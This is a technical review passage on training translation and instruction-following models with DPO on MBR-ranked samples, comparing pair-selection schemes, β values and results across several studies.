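The source texts for Chinese and English came from the 2020 competition test sets, and those for French and English came from a set of talks. The competition sets contain 2,000 Chinese and 1,418 English sentences, according to *Multilingual Models in Neural Machine Translation* (Yang, 2023), the master's thesis that introduced the method. With eight samples each, the Chinese sentences require 16,000 translations and 128,000 BLEURT calls, far fewer than in the earlier MBR fine-tuning experiments. DPO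 training used no human translations as targets, although every prompt included two translated examples.

The table gives BLEURT and COMET scores, in that order, on test sets that do not overlap with the texts used for DPO. Most of the DPO models used BMW pairs, and all used β = 0.7. "Human-tuned" means BLOOMZ-mt fine-tuned on human translations.

| Model | Test set | Beam search | MBR with 32 samples | Beam search after DPO |
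|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | Chinese to English, 2021 | 59.6 / 76.5 | 62.5 / 77.2 | 62.3 / 77.9 |
| BLOOMZ | English to Chinese, 2021 | 59.2 / 81.1 | 64.7 / 83.0 | 62.5 / 82.7 |
| BLOOMZ | Chinese to English, 2022 | 59.9 / 74.6 | 64.0 / 76.4 | 64.0 / 77.2 |
| BLOOMZ | English to Chinese, 2022 | 55.9 / 76.7 | 64.9 / 80.7 | 64.2 / 82.0 |
| BLOOMZ | French to English | 72.7 / 83.9 | 74.8 / 85.0 | 76.5 / 86.9 |
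| BLOOMZ | English to French | 69.3 / 83.1 | 72.6 / 84.3 | 72.2 / 84.8 |
| BLOOMZ-mt | Chinese to English, 2021 | 60.3 / 77.0 | 63.4 / 78.3 | 63.9 / 78.7 |
| BLOOMZ-mt | English to Chinese, 2021 | 59.2 / 80.9 | 64.9 / 82.9 | 64.0 / 83.6 |
| BLOOMZ-mt | Chinese to English, 2022 | 60.9 / 75.5 | 64.8 / 77.2 | 65.1 / 77.9 |
| BLOOMZ-mt | English to Chinese, 2022 | 59.0 / 79.1 | 66.8 / 82.1 | 67.6 / 83.7 |
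| BLOOMZ-mt | French to English | 74.8 / 85.4 | 76.3 / 86.0 | 76.5 / 86.8 |
| BLOOMZ-mt | English to French | 70.3 / 83.5 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 71.9 / 84.6 |
| Human-tuned | Chinese to English, 2021 | 64.3 / 79.4 | 66.8 / 80.4 | 66.0 / 80.8 |
| Human-tuned | English to Chinese, 2021 | 62.6 / 83.0 | 66.7 / 84.4 | 64.2 / 83.9 |
| Human-tuned | Chinese to English, 2022 | 62.6 / 76.5 | 67.1 / 78.9 | 66.5 / 79.6 |
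| Human-tuned | English to Chinese, 2022 | 65.6 / 83.1 | 71.0 / 85.1 | 69.5 / 85.6 |
| Human-tuned | French to English | 76.9 / 86.6 | 78.2 / 86.9 | 76.4 / 83.4 |
| Human-tuned | English to French | 71.2 / 83.8 | 74.9 / 83.3 | 72.4 / 83.8 |

DPO raised the average beam search scores of BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt by about 4 BLEURT points and a little over 2 COMET points. This brought both models close to the scores of MBR decoding with 32 samples, with only one beam search per translation. The models also learned the ranking, as the median reward margin on held-out Chinese sentences from 2018 rose throughout training.

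The main weakness of this evidence is that Yang and colleagues used BLEURT both to rank the training samples and as their main measure of success. They had no human ratings of their translations. They cite the earlier study in which professional translators preferred translations from MBR decoding with BLEURT to those from beam search, but the preferred translations came from MBR decoding itself, not from a model trained on its rankings. The later tests by Kovacs and colleagues also cast doubt on selection with a single metric.

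The other metrics make it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting BLEURT. On COMET, the trained versions of BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt beat MBR decoding with 32 samples in 11 of 12 comparisons. COMET may share some of BLEURT's errors, but BLEU does not depend on human ratings. Compared with beam search, MBR decoding with 32 samples lowered BLEU in all 12 comparisons, by about two points on average, while DPO raised it in all 12, by an average of 2.1 points for BLOOMZ and 1.0 for BLOOMZ-mt. One likely reason is that the trained models used beam search, which favours common wordings, while MBR decoding returned one of 32 random samples.

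The model tuned on human translations had higher BLEU scores than BLOOMZ-mt after DPO on all six test sets, by 2.4 to 8.0 points, but lower COMET scores on five of them. Its higher BLEU scores may partly reflect how closely it had copied the style of the competition's translators. For translation between Chinese and English, applying DPO to this model raised its BLEURT and COMET scores further on every test set, so the two kinds of training can complement each other.

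### A failure on French

DPO made the human-tuned model's French-to-English translations worse, lowering BLEU from 44.2 to 27.3 and COMET from 86.6 to 83.4. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in BLEU to over-generation, meaning that the model produced more text than the translation required. BLEURT fell only from 76.9 to 76.4, so checking it alone would have missed most of the damage.

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result to a weak signal for DPO, because MBR decoding did not consistently improve this model on French. MBR decoding with eight samples, the number used in the model's training, raised BLEURT by 0.4 and COMET by 0.1. From English to French, MBR decoding with 32 samples raised BLEURT by 3.7 points but lowered COMET by 0.5 and BLEU by 8.6, which suggests that selection was exploiting weaknesses in BLEURT.

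But a weak signal cannot be the whole explanation. MBR decoding with eight samples improved BLOOMZ-mt's translations from French by only 0.6 BLEURT points and 0.1 COMET points, yet DPO then improved them by 1.7 and 1.4. BLOOMZ-mt was also trained on BMW pairs from 16 samples, while the human-tuned model was trained on BW pairs from eight. Yang and colleagues did not test which difference mattered. A sensible precaution is to check that MBR decoding improves several metrics on a sample of the data before training on its rankings.

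### How β changes the result

Yang and colleagues also varied β while training BLOOMZ-mt to translate from Chinese to English. They used eight samples per sentence and pairs with a stride of two.

| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

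At β = 0.1, BLEURT rose by more than four points, while BLEU fell by 6.5 and COMET by 5.7. Yang and colleagues noticed that low values of β led to repetitive translations, which BLEU and COMET penalized but BLEURT did not. A developer who tuned β on BLEURT alone would choose 0.3 and get a model worse than the original on BLEU and COMET.

At 0.7, BLEURT and COMET improved and BLEU stayed the same. At 0.9, all three metrics were better than before training, but the BLEURT gain shrank to 1.5 points. Using 0.7 for the main experiments was therefore a compromise between metrics. Yang and colleagues made this comparison on the 2021 test set, which also appears in the main results, so the 2021 Chinese to English score may be slightly too high. Gains were similar on other test sets, so this cannot explain the whole improvement.

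### Comparing the schemes

The four schemes produced the following BLEURT scores on the same Chinese-to-English test set. The strided scheme used strides of two, four and eight for the three sample sizes, so it always had three pairs per sentence.

| Scheme | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BW | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| BMW | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
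| Consecutive pairs with a stride | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Yang and colleagues label the model in this comparison BLOOMZ, but it was probably BLOOMZ-mt. In the main results, BLOOMZ-mt scored 63.9 with BMW and eight samples, the same as in this comparison, while BLOOMZ scored 62.3. If the model was BLOOMZ-mt, it scored 60.3 with beam search before BMW training, and MBR decoding raised that to 61.6 with eight samples and 63.4 with 32. BMW training on eight samples would then have done better than MBR decoding with 32. This is possible because training combines evidence from many sentences, so random errors in ranking each sentence's samples can partly cancel out.

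The differences between BW and BMW were small and may be due to chance. The strided scheme with eight samples scored 62.3 here but 63.3 in the comparison of β values, apparently with the same settings. That discrepancy is larger than any difference between BW and BMW. Consecutive pairs were clearly worse with 32 samples, where training on 31 pairs per sentence barely improved the model.

Consecutive pairs work badly partly because many of them are in the wrong order. In the thesis, Yang scored BLOOMZ's samples with BLEURT against human translations and counted the pairs that the MBR ranking had reversed. With eight samples, 7.4% of BW pairs were reversed. The share fell to 3.3% with 16 samples and 1.4% with 32. For consecutive pairs from eight samples, it was 38.7%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A stride of two lowered it to 31.7%.

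Sets with fewer reversed pairs did not reliably produce better models, though. In the thesis, which used BLOOMZ with eight translated examples in the prompt, beam search scored 59.6 before training. Training on BW pairs raised this to 60.5 with eight samples and 60.7 with 16. With 32 samples, the set with the fewest reversed pairs, the score was 59.6, the same as before training. Consecutive pairs from eight samples lowered it to 57.6. The gains in the thesis were smaller than those in the later paper.

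The best result in the thesis came from a fifth scheme, which added the beam search translation to the eight samples. It paired the best sample with the beam search output, the beam search output with the worst sample, and the best sample with the worst. The resulting model scored 62.2, slightly above MBR decoding with eight samples (61.9). Beam search would otherwise supply the final translation, so these pairs compare its output with a better translation and a worse one. But when Yang repeated the experiment with 16 samples, the gain disappeared.

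*Direct Preference Optimisation for Natural Language Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Khnaisser, 2024), a later thesis from the same university, tests whether the schemes rank in the same order outside translation. The tasks were summarizing news articles, answering questions that require some reasoning, and writing a question about a paragraph. The models were Mistral and Zephyr, both with 7 billion parameters, and they generated 32 samples per prompt. BERTScore was the utility. The table gives BERTScore and METEOR, in that order, for the value of β with the highest BERTScore.

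| Task | Beam search | MBR decoding | BW | BMW | Stride of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 85.6 / 25.6 | 86.2 / 26.3 | 86.0 / 26.0 | 86.2 / 26.6 | 85.5 / 24.8 |
| Answering questions | 86.0 / 27.0 | 87.2 / 25.0 | 87.2 / 28.2 | 87.4 / 28.5 | 87.1 / 27.1 |
| Writing questions | 87.9 / 38.4 | 89.6 / 40.5 | 90.8 / 42.5 | 91.1 / 42.8 | 88.6 / 39.5 |

BMW came first and the strided pairs last on all three tasks. The advantage of BMW over BW is small, and in question answering it depends on β. BMW had the higher BERTScore only at β = 0.01, while BW was ahead at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. BMW was more robust in question generation, where at β = 0.1 the model trained on BW pairs produced unusable output but the BMW model still scored above beam search on both metrics.

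Khnaisser argues that BMW works best because the middle sample teaches the model the order of the ranking. The evidence is that the reward margins for both kinds of BMW pair rose during training. But BW can also place the middle sample between the other two, as the simplified example showed, and BMW has twice as many pairs and keeps changing the model for longer. To separate these explanations, one could train on BW pairs for twice as many steps, or with a lower β, and see whether BMW's advantage remains.

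The margin between the middle and worst samples grew larger than the one between the best and middle samples. Khnaisser expected them to be equal, since the middle sample is halfway down the ranking, and attributes the difference to DPO's tendency to concentrate on avoiding bad outputs. The scores may also contribute, because the worst sample is often an outlier, like A in the four-output example, so equal distances in rank can correspond to very unequal distances in quality.

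Khnaisser also compared each MBR ranking with a ranking by similarity to the human answer. The correlation was 0.48 for question generation and 0.44 for summarization, but only 0.05 for question answering. Training still improved the question-answering scores. The model may have learned features of a typical answer, such as its length or phrasing, instead of which answers were right. BERTScore and METEOR can't be used to check this, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with a right one.

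### When the winner becomes less probable

The DPO loss falls as the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's, which can happen even when both become less probable. If the winner's probability falls by half and the loser's by nine tenths, the margin is β × log 5, the same as if the winner's probability had risen fivefold and the loser's had not changed. The probability taken from the pair goes to other texts. These may be better translations than the winner, but the loss doesn't ensure that they are.

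This happened in both theses. In Yang's experiments with BW pairs, the winners' probability fell during training while the losers' fell faster. Yang tried to correct it by adding a second term to the loss:

γ log(1 + eʷ), where w = −β log( p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) )

The term grows when the winner becomes less probable than under the reference model, and γ sets its weight. With γ at 0.1 and 1, the winners' probability rose as intended, and BLEURT was 60.7 and 59.7 respectively, compared with 60.5 without the term. The best score, 61.1, came with γ at 0.01. A small amount of this correction may help, but raising the winners' probability did not reliably improve the translations. The term also reduced the harm from training too long. After a second pass through the data, the model trained without it fell to 58.5, while the one with γ at 0.01 scored 59.9.

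Khnaisser compared DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which labels single outputs as desirable or undesirable and needs no pairs. On the same best and worst samples, KTO training raised the probability of the desirable outputs, while DPO training lowered it. Khnaisser concluded that DPO was better suited to MBR rankings, because a sample's MBR score is a comparison with other samples and gives little information about the sample on its own.

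The scores only partly support that conclusion. With the settings that gave BW pairs their highest BERTScore, DPO scored higher on BERTScore than KTO at β = 0.1 in two tasks and tied in the third. KTO was ahead on METEOR in all three, by 26.7 to 26.0 for summaries, 28.6 to 28.2 for answers and 44.0 to 42.5 for questions. DPO was ahead on ROUGE by 0.1 points for summaries and by 0.8 or 0.9 for answers, depending on the version of the metric. BERTScore is the least independent of these measures because it was also used to rank the training samples, and METEOR and ROUGE disagree with each other. Adding more undesirable samples to the KTO data generally lowered BERTScore, and the question-answering model produced unusable output when there were four undesirable samples for every desirable one.

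## Which pairs teach the model most

Yang's count of reversed pairs showed that an MBR ranking is more reliable for distant ranks than for neighbouring ones. At the start of DPO, a reversed pair pushes the model as hard in the wrong direction as a correct pair does in the right one, so the two roughly cancel. If a fraction e of the pairs is reversed, the net push is about 1 − 2e times what error-free pairs would give. With eight samples, this factor is 85% for Yang's best-and-worst pairs and 23% for the consecutive pairs.

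Widely separated pairs can also be less useful, because the worst of many samples may be truncated, repetitive or off topic, and learning to avoid such a text teaches the model little about choosing between two decent ones. The model can learn a finer distinction from two good translations that differ in one word, if they are ranked correctly.

### When a pair stops contributing

The gradient of the DPO loss, which gives the direction and strength of each training step, shows both effects. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

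∇L = −β (1 − σ(M)) [ ∇log p_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log p_θ(y_l | x) ]

If both texts open with the same ten tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel inside the bracket, and the pair trains the model only on what follows. Two nearly identical texts can therefore produce a small step even when the ranking is right.

The factor in front of the bracket starts at 0.5β for every pair and shrinks as the reward margin M grows. At a margin of 4 it is 0.018β, so the pair has less than 4% of its original influence. A pair with a garbled loser probably reaches that margin early, because the model can make garbled text less probable without changing much else. After that, the pair hardly affects the model.

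*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) turns this into a selection rule. For each prompt, it picks the pair with the largest value of σ(−ẑ) × Δq, where ẑ is an estimate of the margin and Δq is the difference in utility between the two texts. A pair scores high only if the texts clearly differ in quality and the margin is still small.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn from pairs with a worthless loser. They trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, using correct programs from GPT-4o as winners. When the losers were gibberish of matching length, DPO did little better than further fine-tuning on the winners alone, except with the smallest model, which gained more. Real but incorrect programs worked better as losers at every model size, even when they came from unrelated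 prompts. The loser apparently has to resemble the kind of text the task calls for.

### How bad the loser should be

The usual way to build pairs with a reward model, the counterpart of BW, is to sample several responses and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how this method performs as the number of samples grows. They trained the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, after first fine-tuning the base versions for chat. They scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM and measured success by the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

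None of the four models improved steadily with more samples. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 23.75% before training. The middle column gives the average position of the lowest reward if rewards follow a normal distribution, where σ is one standard deviation.

| Samples per prompt | Lowest reward, relative to the mean | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.2σ | 45.23% |
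| 20 | −1.9σ | 46.88% |
| 60 | −2.3σ | 42.98% |
| 400 | −3.0σ | 42.01% |

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They took the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the highest and the lowest. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each model, 84 in all. In most cases the best version was trained on the pair with its winner at μ + 2σ and its loser at μ − 2σ. They then repeated the experiment for 11 of the pairs with 400 samples, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table's columns give the loser's position.

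| Winner | Lowest | μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.01 | 49.09 | 48.27 | 48.21 | 42.32 | 28.42 |
| μ + 2σ | 39.35 | 50.71 | 48.41 | 46.79 | 35.15 | – |

Pairs of two good responses did worst, and pairs that included the lowest-scoring response also did poorly. Xiao and colleagues recommend μ − 2σ for the loser and call that position crucial. The results better support a looser rule of avoiding the lowest-scoring response and keeping a clear gap between winner and loser. With the highest-scoring response as the winner, win rates for the three loser positions from μ − 2σ to μ differ by at most 0.9 points, while the standard error of a win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can be as large as 1.8 points.

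A response at μ − 2σ is still very poor. Only 2.3% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so it would be about ninth from the bottom among 400. The lowest response would be only about one standard deviation further down, yet using it as the loser instead lowers performance by 7 to 11 points. Such a large drop for a small step in reward suggests that many of the lowest responses are failures of a different kind. The test of more extreme positions can't settle this. With 200 samples, losers at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ gave about the same result as the lowest response, but so few samples lie that far out that the closest one will often be the lowest response itself.

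Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting. Pairs of the highest and lowest responses produced the lowest training loss of the six kinds they tracked, but not the best model. When the winner was the highest response and the loser was at μ + 2σ, the loss hardly fell. They also argue mathematically that the reward gap between the extremes grows with the number of samples, roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), until the DPO loss is saturated. This argument is less convincing, because the margin in that loss is computed from probability ratios, not reward scores, so a wide reward gap doesn't reduce a pair's influence at the start. The pair loses influence only as training widens the margin between the two texts, which is likely to happen quickly when one of them is very bad.

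In practice, Xiao and colleagues pair the highest-scoring of all n samples with the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They treat the lowest of five as a substitute for μ − 2σ, although in a normal distribution it would average only 1.2σ below the mean. The flat stretch in the table explains why either could work. With this method, scores rose as n grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop after 100 with Llama 3 8B Instruct. With a second reward model, Skywork, scores also rose, then levelled off.

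The gain from taking more samples is modest. With 400 samples, pairing the highest-scoring response with one at μ − 2σ gave a result of 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for pairing the highest and lowest of five samples. Xiao and colleagues also cite an earlier group's result of 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples. Using 80 times as many samples therefore improved the result by about four points over the first baseline and about one point over the second.

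### Which comparisons the data leaves out

Extreme pairs also narrow the range of comparisons that a model sees. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analysed this for reward models, whose training loss has the same form as DPO's. Increasing the number of samples, N, proportionally widens the score differences that the reward model should learn, so a small error is less likely to reverse the order of two responses. But as N grows, best-and-worst data increasingly compares almost only the very best and very worst possible responses, with little information about the order of those in between.

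In a simulation where the losers were independent random samples, the best N depended on the amount of data. Large N was better with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real chat responses, Pukdee and colleagues found that large N was again better with little data, but with more data small N only matched it. For example, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and the smaller N needed half as many generated responses in total.

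This analysis suggests another reason BMW might beat BW, since the middle sample restores some of the missing comparisons. But Pukdee and colleagues did not test BMW or train a language model on their pairs.

### Losers that the model is likely to produce

A bad text that the model would almost never write hardly needs correcting. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, therefore select pairs by the model's own confidence as well as by reward. Their method, confidence-reward driven preference optimization, comes in two versions:

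CR+ = K [R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)] + [log p_ref(y_l | x) − log p_ref(y_w | x)]

CR× = [R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)] × [log p_ref(y_l | x) − log p_ref(y_w | x)]

R is the reward, and p_ref is the model before DPO. The first bracket is large when the winner is much better than the loser. The second is large when the model gives the loser a higher probability than the winner. K puts the two on a similar scale, and Cui and colleagues set it to 50.

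CR+ estimates how much training would change the model's preference between the two texts, on the assumption that a trained model's probabilities follow the reward. CR× is based on the size of the loss. Cui and colleagues couldn't use the DPO loss because it is the same for every pair at the start of training, so they used the loss of a related method that has no reference model.

The winner is always the sample with the highest reward. To choose the loser, the method discards every candidate less probable than the winner and picks the one with the highest score from the rest. In an invented example, the winner has a reward of 0.90 and a log probability of −14.

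| Possible loser | Reward | Log probability | CR+ | CR× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | −30 | 9 | −8 |
| Y | 0.75 | −10 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.60 | −11 | 18 | 0.9 |

Selecting by reward alone would pick X, the worst text, but the model is already very unlikely to produce it. Both versions of the method discard X and pick Z, which is clearly worse than the winner and more probable.

Cui and colleagues tested this on ALMA-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, in ten directions between English and five other languages. They drew 64 translations per sentence and used the average of two large metrics, xCOMET and CometKiwi-XL, as the reward. For comparison, they built BW and BMW pairs from MBR scores with BLEURT as the utility. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, on metrics not used in the reward.

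| Training pairs | CometKiwi | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.40 | 85.59 | – |
| MBR score, BW | 81.74 | 85.89 | 74.63 |
| MBR score, BMW | 81.67 | 85.88 | 74.60 |
| Highest and lowest reward | 81.94 | 85.94 | – |
| Confidence only | 81.78 | 85.92 | – |
| CR+ | 82.18 | 86.18 | 74.97 |
| CR× | 82.17 | 86.12 | 74.90 |

CR+ raised COMET by 0.59 points, about twice the gain from BW pairs with MBR scores. It also did better on BLEURT, even though BLEURT was used to rank the samples for the MBR pairs. The fairest test of the confidence term compares CR+ with pairing the highest- and lowest-reward samples, because both methods use the same winners. CR+ scored 0.24 points higher on both CometKiwi and COMET in that test. These are small differences in automatic metric scores, and Cui and colleagues had no human ratings.

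They also tested a rule that keeps every pair whose reward gap exceeds a threshold. It left ALMA-7B slightly below its starting COMET score, at 85.47 or 85.53 depending on the threshold. The wide gaps may not be the cause, because the rule also distributed the data unevenly across languages. At one threshold it kept about three pairs per sentence for English to Chinese, but for English to German it kept pairs for only a fifth of the sentences.

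On NLLB, an older type of translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, CR+ raised COMET from 83.62 to 84.69. BW pairs from MBR scores reached 84.47 and BMW pairs 84.21. BMW had no advantage over BW on either model, though it did in Khnaisser's experiments.

Cui and colleagues also plotted the probabilities of the selected texts. In BW pairs from MBR scores, the winner tended to be more probable than the loser before any training. This is expected because the MBR score favours texts that resemble many of the model's samples. Such pairs still influence DPO, because the loss depends on how much the model's preference for the winner has grown since the start of training, not just on whether the winner is more probable. But some of that training strengthens preferences the model already has.

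The results of Cai and colleagues suggest the opposite. From eight incorrect programs per prompt, they selected losers to which the reference model assigned either higher or lower probability. They kept only prompts where the selected losers passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Training with the less probable losers produced better models for every source of incorrect programs. When the incorrect programs came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average success rate was 63.14% with the less probable losers and 61.88% with the more probable ones.

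One possible explanation is that a probable but incorrect program is often nearly right, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of much of what a correct program needs. The experiments also differ in the source of the winners. GPT-4o wrote them for Cai and colleagues, while Cui and colleagues sampled winners and losers from the same model. Neither group tested the other's setting, so choosing probable losers, as CRPO does, has support in translation but may not work elsewhere.

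### Choosing a winner the reward model has not overrated

The winner can be a problem too, because the response with the highest reward is the one whose reward is most likely to be inflated. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, moving the winner from μ + 2σ up to the highest response brought no gain when the loser was at μ − 2σ. Jinnai and colleagues address this risk by adding the MBR score to the reward. Their method selects the response with the highest value of

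R(x, y) + λ (1/N) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

They call the weight β, but this report uses λ to avoid confusion with the β in DPO. At λ = 0, the method is best-of-N with the reward model. As λ grows without limit, the reward stops mattering and the method becomes MBR decoding.

Suppose that response A has a reward of 2.0 and an average similarity of 0.5 to the other samples, while B has 1.8 and 0.7. B scores higher only when λ is above 1. The MBR term therefore penalizes a response that earns a high reward through an unusual feature, but not a flaw that most of the samples share.

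The best λ in the experiments ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because reward models use different scales. Jinnai and colleagues chose λ using a second, more accurate reward model, Eurus, and as few as ten prompts were enough to get close to the best value. The MBR term helped most when the reward model used for selection agreed poorly with the one used for evaluation. When the two were closely related, the best λ was near zero.

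For the DPO experiment, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt from a version of Mistral 7B. They chose the winner by the combined score and always used the response with the lowest reward as the loser. On all three datasets, one of general instructions and two about helpfulness and harmlessness, models trained on these pairs got higher scores from Eurus than models whose winners were chosen by reward alone. GPT-4o also graded them higher on 300 prompts from each dataset. Training on either kind of pair worked better than training on pairs built from only two random samples.

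This is good evidence that agreement between samples can improve the choice of winner when the reward model is weak. The experiment didn't test the choice of loser, which was the same in both conditions. With 128 samples, that loser was also the kind of extreme response that Xiao and colleagues advise against.

### What carries over to MBR scores

The evidence against using the lowest-ranked sample as the loser comes from reward scores, which can rank samples differently from MBR scores. A reward model rates each response separately, so its lowest-ranked response is one it rated poorly. The sample with the lowest MBR score is the one least like the others, which may be a failed output or a valid but unusual answer. In the faulty-router example, DPO on the best and worst samples could teach the model to avoid one of two acceptable answers. The case for a less extreme loser may therefore be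 stronger with MBR scores on open-ended prompts.

For translation, the number of samples matters more. Yang and colleagues used 8 to 32 samples per sentence. If MBR scores were normally distributed, the worst of 8 would average about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 32 about 2.1. The losers in BW pairs from 32 samples may thus already be close to the position that Xiao and colleagues recommend, and the decline they found might appear only with larger pools.

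The table shows which kinds of pairs each group tested, apart from pairs of neighbouring ranks.

| Study | Score | Best and worst | BMW | Best and one intermediate loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | MBR | Yes | Yes | No |
| Khnaisser | MBR | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cui and colleagues | MBR | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Reward | Yes | No | Yes, chosen partly by confidence |
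| Xiao and colleagues | Reward | Yes | No | Yes, chosen by position |

None of these studies compares all three kinds of pairs using the same score. Xiao and colleagues came closest. They trained separate models on pairs of the highest-scoring response and an average one, and on pairs of an average response and the lowest-scoring one. BMW combines similar pairs in one training set, which Xiao and colleagues did not try. A direct comparison would rank one set of samples by MBR score, build all three kinds of pairs from it, and train a model on each kind for the same number of steps.

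## Instruction following and error marking: the method outside translation

Most of the evidence for training on MBR rankings comes from translation. Open-ended instructions are a harder test, because good answers differ more and a model judge usually grades them. Wu and colleagues showed that MBR decoding with a judge improves chatbot answers at test time, and they also trained models on the resulting rankings.

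### Three rounds of self-training

They started from the base versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, since Meta's chat versions might carry biases from earlier training. They first fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with GPT-3.5, using only the first exchange of each conversation. Each round of preference training then had four steps:

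1. Sample 12 answers from the current model to each of 3,000 new UltraChat prompts.
2. Rank them by MBR score, with Prometheus-2-7B as the utility.
3. Pair the best answer to each prompt with the worst (BW).
4. Train the current model on these pairs with DPO, using β = 0.1 and five passes through the data.

The next round started from the resulting model. With 12 answers per prompt, a round needs 36,000 generations and up to 432,000 calls to the judge.

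The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and first-turn MT-Bench scores. GPT-4o graded both, as in the test-time experiments. The models used greedy search in every row except the second, where the starting model used MBR decoding with 30 samples. The third row shows ordinary fine-tuning on 12,000 UltraChat examples, equal to the total number of prompts used in the initial fine-tuning and the three rounds.

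| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model with MBR decoding | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,000 examples | 6.35 | 9.40 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 1 | 5.78 | 10.3 | 5.78 | 6.08 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 2 | 6.22 | 11.2 | 5.91 | 6.41 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
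| MBR pairs, round 1 | 5.68 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| MBR pairs, round 2 | 7.22 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| MBR pairs, round 3 | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After three rounds, the 7B model scored higher on both benchmarks than the 13B model had at the start. On AlpacaEval it recovered about three quarters of the gain from MBR decoding, and in the other three columns the trained models beat MBR decoding. They can do so because the second and third rounds select from the samples of an already improved model, while MBR decoding with the starting model can only return one of that model's samples.

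The best-of-N pairs came from the same judge grading without a reference. After one round, models trained on them did about as well on AlpacaEval as models trained on the MBR pairs, but by the third round the MBR models were ahead by about 2.5 points at both sizes. In that last round, MT-Bench scores rose by only 0.03 and 0.02, while AlpacaEval win rates still rose by about 1.5 points.

These models were weak to begin with. Self-training raised their AlpacaEval scores to 8.86% and 15.3%, while Meta's own chat versions of the same two models scored 14.4% and 19.0% with greedy search. The experiment shows that the method can improve a lightly trained model with few resources, but not how much it would add to a thoroughly trained one.

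### Preference pairs against winners alone

Wu and colleagues also ran three rounds of supervised self-training on the 7B model. They used the same prompts and the same MBR ranking, but fine-tuned the model only on the best answer to each prompt.

| Round | AlpacaEval, winners only | AlpacaEval, DPO | MT-Bench, winners only | MT-Bench, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.52 | 5.68 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
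| 2 | 6.75 | 7.22 | 5.43 | 6.11 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 8.86 | 5.51 | 6.14 |

On AlpacaEval, DPO's lead was small until the third round. A win rate near 7% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the differences in the first two rounds could be due to chance. On MT-Bench, DPO led from the start, and training on winners alone hardly changed the score.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from contrasting its best and worst answers. Their comparison of DPO with supervised training supports this, but the two differed in more than the loss. With the published settings, each DPO round took 1,875 training steps, while each supervised round took about 280 steps at ten times the learning rate. They also did not try keeping several good answers per prompt, which had helped Wang and colleagues' translation models considerably.

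### Better writing, longer answers

The gains were largest for writing tasks. In mathematics, the 7B model did not improve and the 13B model got slightly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since in a sample of 1,000 only 0.1% were about mathematics and another 0.1% were logic puzzles. The judge may be a second cause, because MBR decoding with Prometheus had also helped less with reasoning than with writing.

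Training did not noticeably damage other abilities. On three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag), scores changed by at most 0.3 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the 7B model gained one point and the 13B model lost one.

Answers grew longer with every round of DPO on MBR pairs, but only slightly longer with best-of-N pairs or supervised training. Unlike AlpacaEval, MT-Bench does not correct for length, so part of the MT-Bench gain may come from a grader that scores more detailed answers higher.

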